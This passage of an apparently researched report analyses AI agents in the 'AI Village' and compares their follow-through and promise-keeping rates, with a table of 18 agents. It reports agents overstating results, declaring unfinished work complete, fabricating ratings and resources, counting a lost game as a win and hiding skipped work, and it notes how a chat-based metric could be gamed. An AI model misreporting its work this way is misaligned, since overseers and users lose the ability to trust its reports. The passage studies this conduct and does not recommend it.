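The difference between them is one point, with a margin of error of √(10.5² + 7.1²), or about 13 points. Shrinking that margin to one point would take about 11,600 requests from each agent. The real uncertainty is larger than the margin suggests, because the formula treats every request as independent, but agents often send the same request several times.

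The following table applies the same calculation to 18 agents. Its last column allows for uncertainty about what the follow-through rate measures. AI Digest gives one number of requests for both the agreement rate and the follow-through rate, but does not say whether follow-through is a share of all requests or only of those the agent agreed to. No agent's follow-through rate exceeds its agreement rate, even for Claude Opus 5, which agreed to only 64 percent of requests. This suggests that follow-through is a share of all requests. If so, dividing it by the agreement rate gives the share of promises kept.

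| Agent | Requests | Agreed | Follow-through | Margin, in points | Promises kept, if the base is all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 175 | 98% | 95% | ±3 | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 125 | 94% | 92% | ±5 | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 427 | 97% | 91% | ±3 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 332 | 97% | 90% | ±3 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 263 | 96% | 90% | ±4 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 242 | 94% | 90% | ±4 | 96% |
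| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 450 | 96% | 88% | ±3 | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 224 | 96% | 86% | ±5 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52 | 86% | 85% | ±10 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74 | 87% | 84% | ±8 | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 223 | 91% | 83% | ±5 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 40 | 97% | 83% | ±12 | 86% |
| o3 | 51 | 100% | 82% | ±11 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93 | 89% | 82% | ±8 | 92% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 116 | 99% | 81% | ±7 | 82% |
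| GPT-5.4 | 182 | 82% | 79% | ±6 | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 116 | 90% | 62% | ±9 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 64% | 58% | ±16 | 91% |

The choice of base changes the order a good deal. GPT-5.4 has one of the lowest follow-through figures, but it may have kept about 96 percent of its promises and declined more requests. The figure for Opus 5 in AI Digest's *Claude Opus 5* also rises, from 58 to 91 percent, when the base changes. GPT-5 has the second-lowest follow-through and the lowest share of promises kept. The three agents in the table that had left the Village by February 2026 (o3, 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4) come out at 82 to 86 percent of promises kept, and all the others except GPT-5 at about 90 percent or more. That fits the idea that newer agents finish more of what they take on, although better tools could also explain it.

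Neither column measures honesty. Gemini 3.5 Flash has the highest follow-through, but AI Digest says its reports "routinely outrun what it actually checked". GPT-5 has the lowest follow-through among agents with more than a hundred requests, but it documented its work so heavily that Binksmith told it to stop, and it agreed that its "evidence discipline" had become overbearing. Still, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5*, it certified chapters of an online novel as live, then found that some of the files were error pages and corrected this publicly.

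The figures also leave out most of the work in which false reports arise. No teammate asked o3 for a budget or asked Opus 4 to claim 50 tests, so the figures exclude those episodes. If AI Digest's software judges follow-through from the chat, an agent could raise its score by falsely announcing that it had finished a job.

### One copy of each model, with one memory

The Village has one running copy of each model, apart from a second Claude Opus 4.5 that runs in the programming tool Claude Code. Each copy keeps its memory file for months. A habit may therefore come from the model or from what happened to that copy. Tekofsky gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which recorded repeated software errors during the merchandise contest and then expected the next misclick to be a bug too. She doesn't know whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have developed the same belief.

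Kozobarich quotes DeepSeek-V3.2 on how it would read its memory the next day: "I will act as though the compression is lossless." One early mistake in a memory file can therefore produce dozens of false reports, and the count would then reflect the file more than the model.

When the staff gave o3 an empty memory file, it still invented names and passwords. This is only partial evidence that o3 tends to make things up, but no claim about another model in the Village is as well supported. Most of the other models have no similar test.

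Agents also influence each other, so a tally by agent can count one mistake against several of them. The claim about Heifer International, for example, counts against five agents but began with Sonnet 4.5. The emails about the word puzzle are a fairer basis for comparison, because each of the four Claudes made up its own false claims. This is good evidence that these models shared a tendency to embellish, at least when promoting something they had built.

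The Village also tests how well agents click and read screens, which Tekofsky calls a weak point, especially for models from early 2025. Some of their false reports may come more from misreading the screen than from a tendency to exaggerate. An agent using typed commands would have avoided many of those errors.

A fair ranking would need several copies of each model, all starting with an empty memory and working alone on the same goal for the same number of hours. The staff have tried a few runs with a single agent and found that it was typically about as effective as the whole Village, but they have not published a count of false reports from those runs.

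### Whether newer models do it less

Newer models seem to invent whole resources less often than o3 did, but they still report unfinished work as finished. Tekofsky found agents more truthful in late 2025 than in the spring, and GPT-5.2's year without an imaginary phone or budget supports her. Overstated results continued throughout 2026, mostly from Anthropic's and Google's agents:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 announced an inventory of 131 items from 10 agents. The real figures were 81 and 7, and it corrected them only after GPT-5.2 asked.
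- Claude Sonnet 5 declared the Japanese version of its website complete when 38 of 83 pages were ready, then retracted the claim.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied research ratings for 160 items that it had generated with a script based on its own expectations. It admitted this after GPT-5.5 challenged it, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*.
- Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 140 games of Gomoku to a computer and reported at least one of the losses as a win. It had read the program's boast, "Ha ha, I won", as its own result, AI Digest reports.

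Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 can be compared more closely, because from July to November 2026 each tried to attract as many daily users as possible to a puzzle game. Opus 4.7 reported up to 32 users a day. After other agents reviewed its final account, it conceded that it had counted automatic signals from the page and could not tell visitors apart, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7*. GPT-5.5's numbers were mostly in single digits, and it warned from the start that they included its own test visits, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.5*. GPT-5.5 was more accurate, but this compares only one copy of each model, and GPT-5.5 had spent the preceding months checking other agents' statistics.

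OpenAI's newer agents tend to make the opposite error, reporting faults that don't exist. GPT-5.4 repeatedly reported that buttons didn't work when its browser was showing an old version of the page. GPT-5.2 claimed that the census data had a defect and later withdrew the claim. But it also approved a batch of census entries with the same one-sentence verdict for each, letting through an earthquake bot that followed fixed rules and used no AI. The lead agent sent the batch back, and GPT-5.2 redid it entry by entry.

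Comparing the agent pages of 2025 and 2026 directly would make the newer agents look worse than they are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote generous pages for o3, 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4. Its page on o3 leaves out the contact list, the telephone and the budget, and AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4* praises that agent's "exceptional productivity" and 52 completed benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which wrote the pages for the current agents, is much more critical, including of other Claude models, so its harsher verdicts on agents such as Haiku 4.5 don't show that honesty declined.

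Tests outside the Village avoid some of these problems. In April 2025, around when o3 joined the Village, the research nonprofit Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3. It found that o3 often claimed to have run code on a computer when it had no tool for doing so, and defended the claim when questioned. This behavior matches o3's later insistence in the Village that it had a phone, and cannot have come from the Village's memory files or from teammates.

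The file-review test by Smyth and colleagues is the best comparison of recent models, because all twelve had the same jobs and instructions. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59 percent for the most candid model to 96 percent for the least candid. With about 65 incomplete reviews per model on average, that gap is too large to be chance. But in mid-2026 none of the twelve could be trusted to admit that it had skipped part of the work.

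OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the company says the model is better than earlier ones at deciding when to fill in routine gaps from context and when to ask focused questions because the answer could change the outcome. An agent that did this would have asked whether there was an event budget before looking for a venue. However, OpenAI is describing how the model handles unclear instructions, and it gives no rate of false reports to compare with those of Smyth and colleagues.
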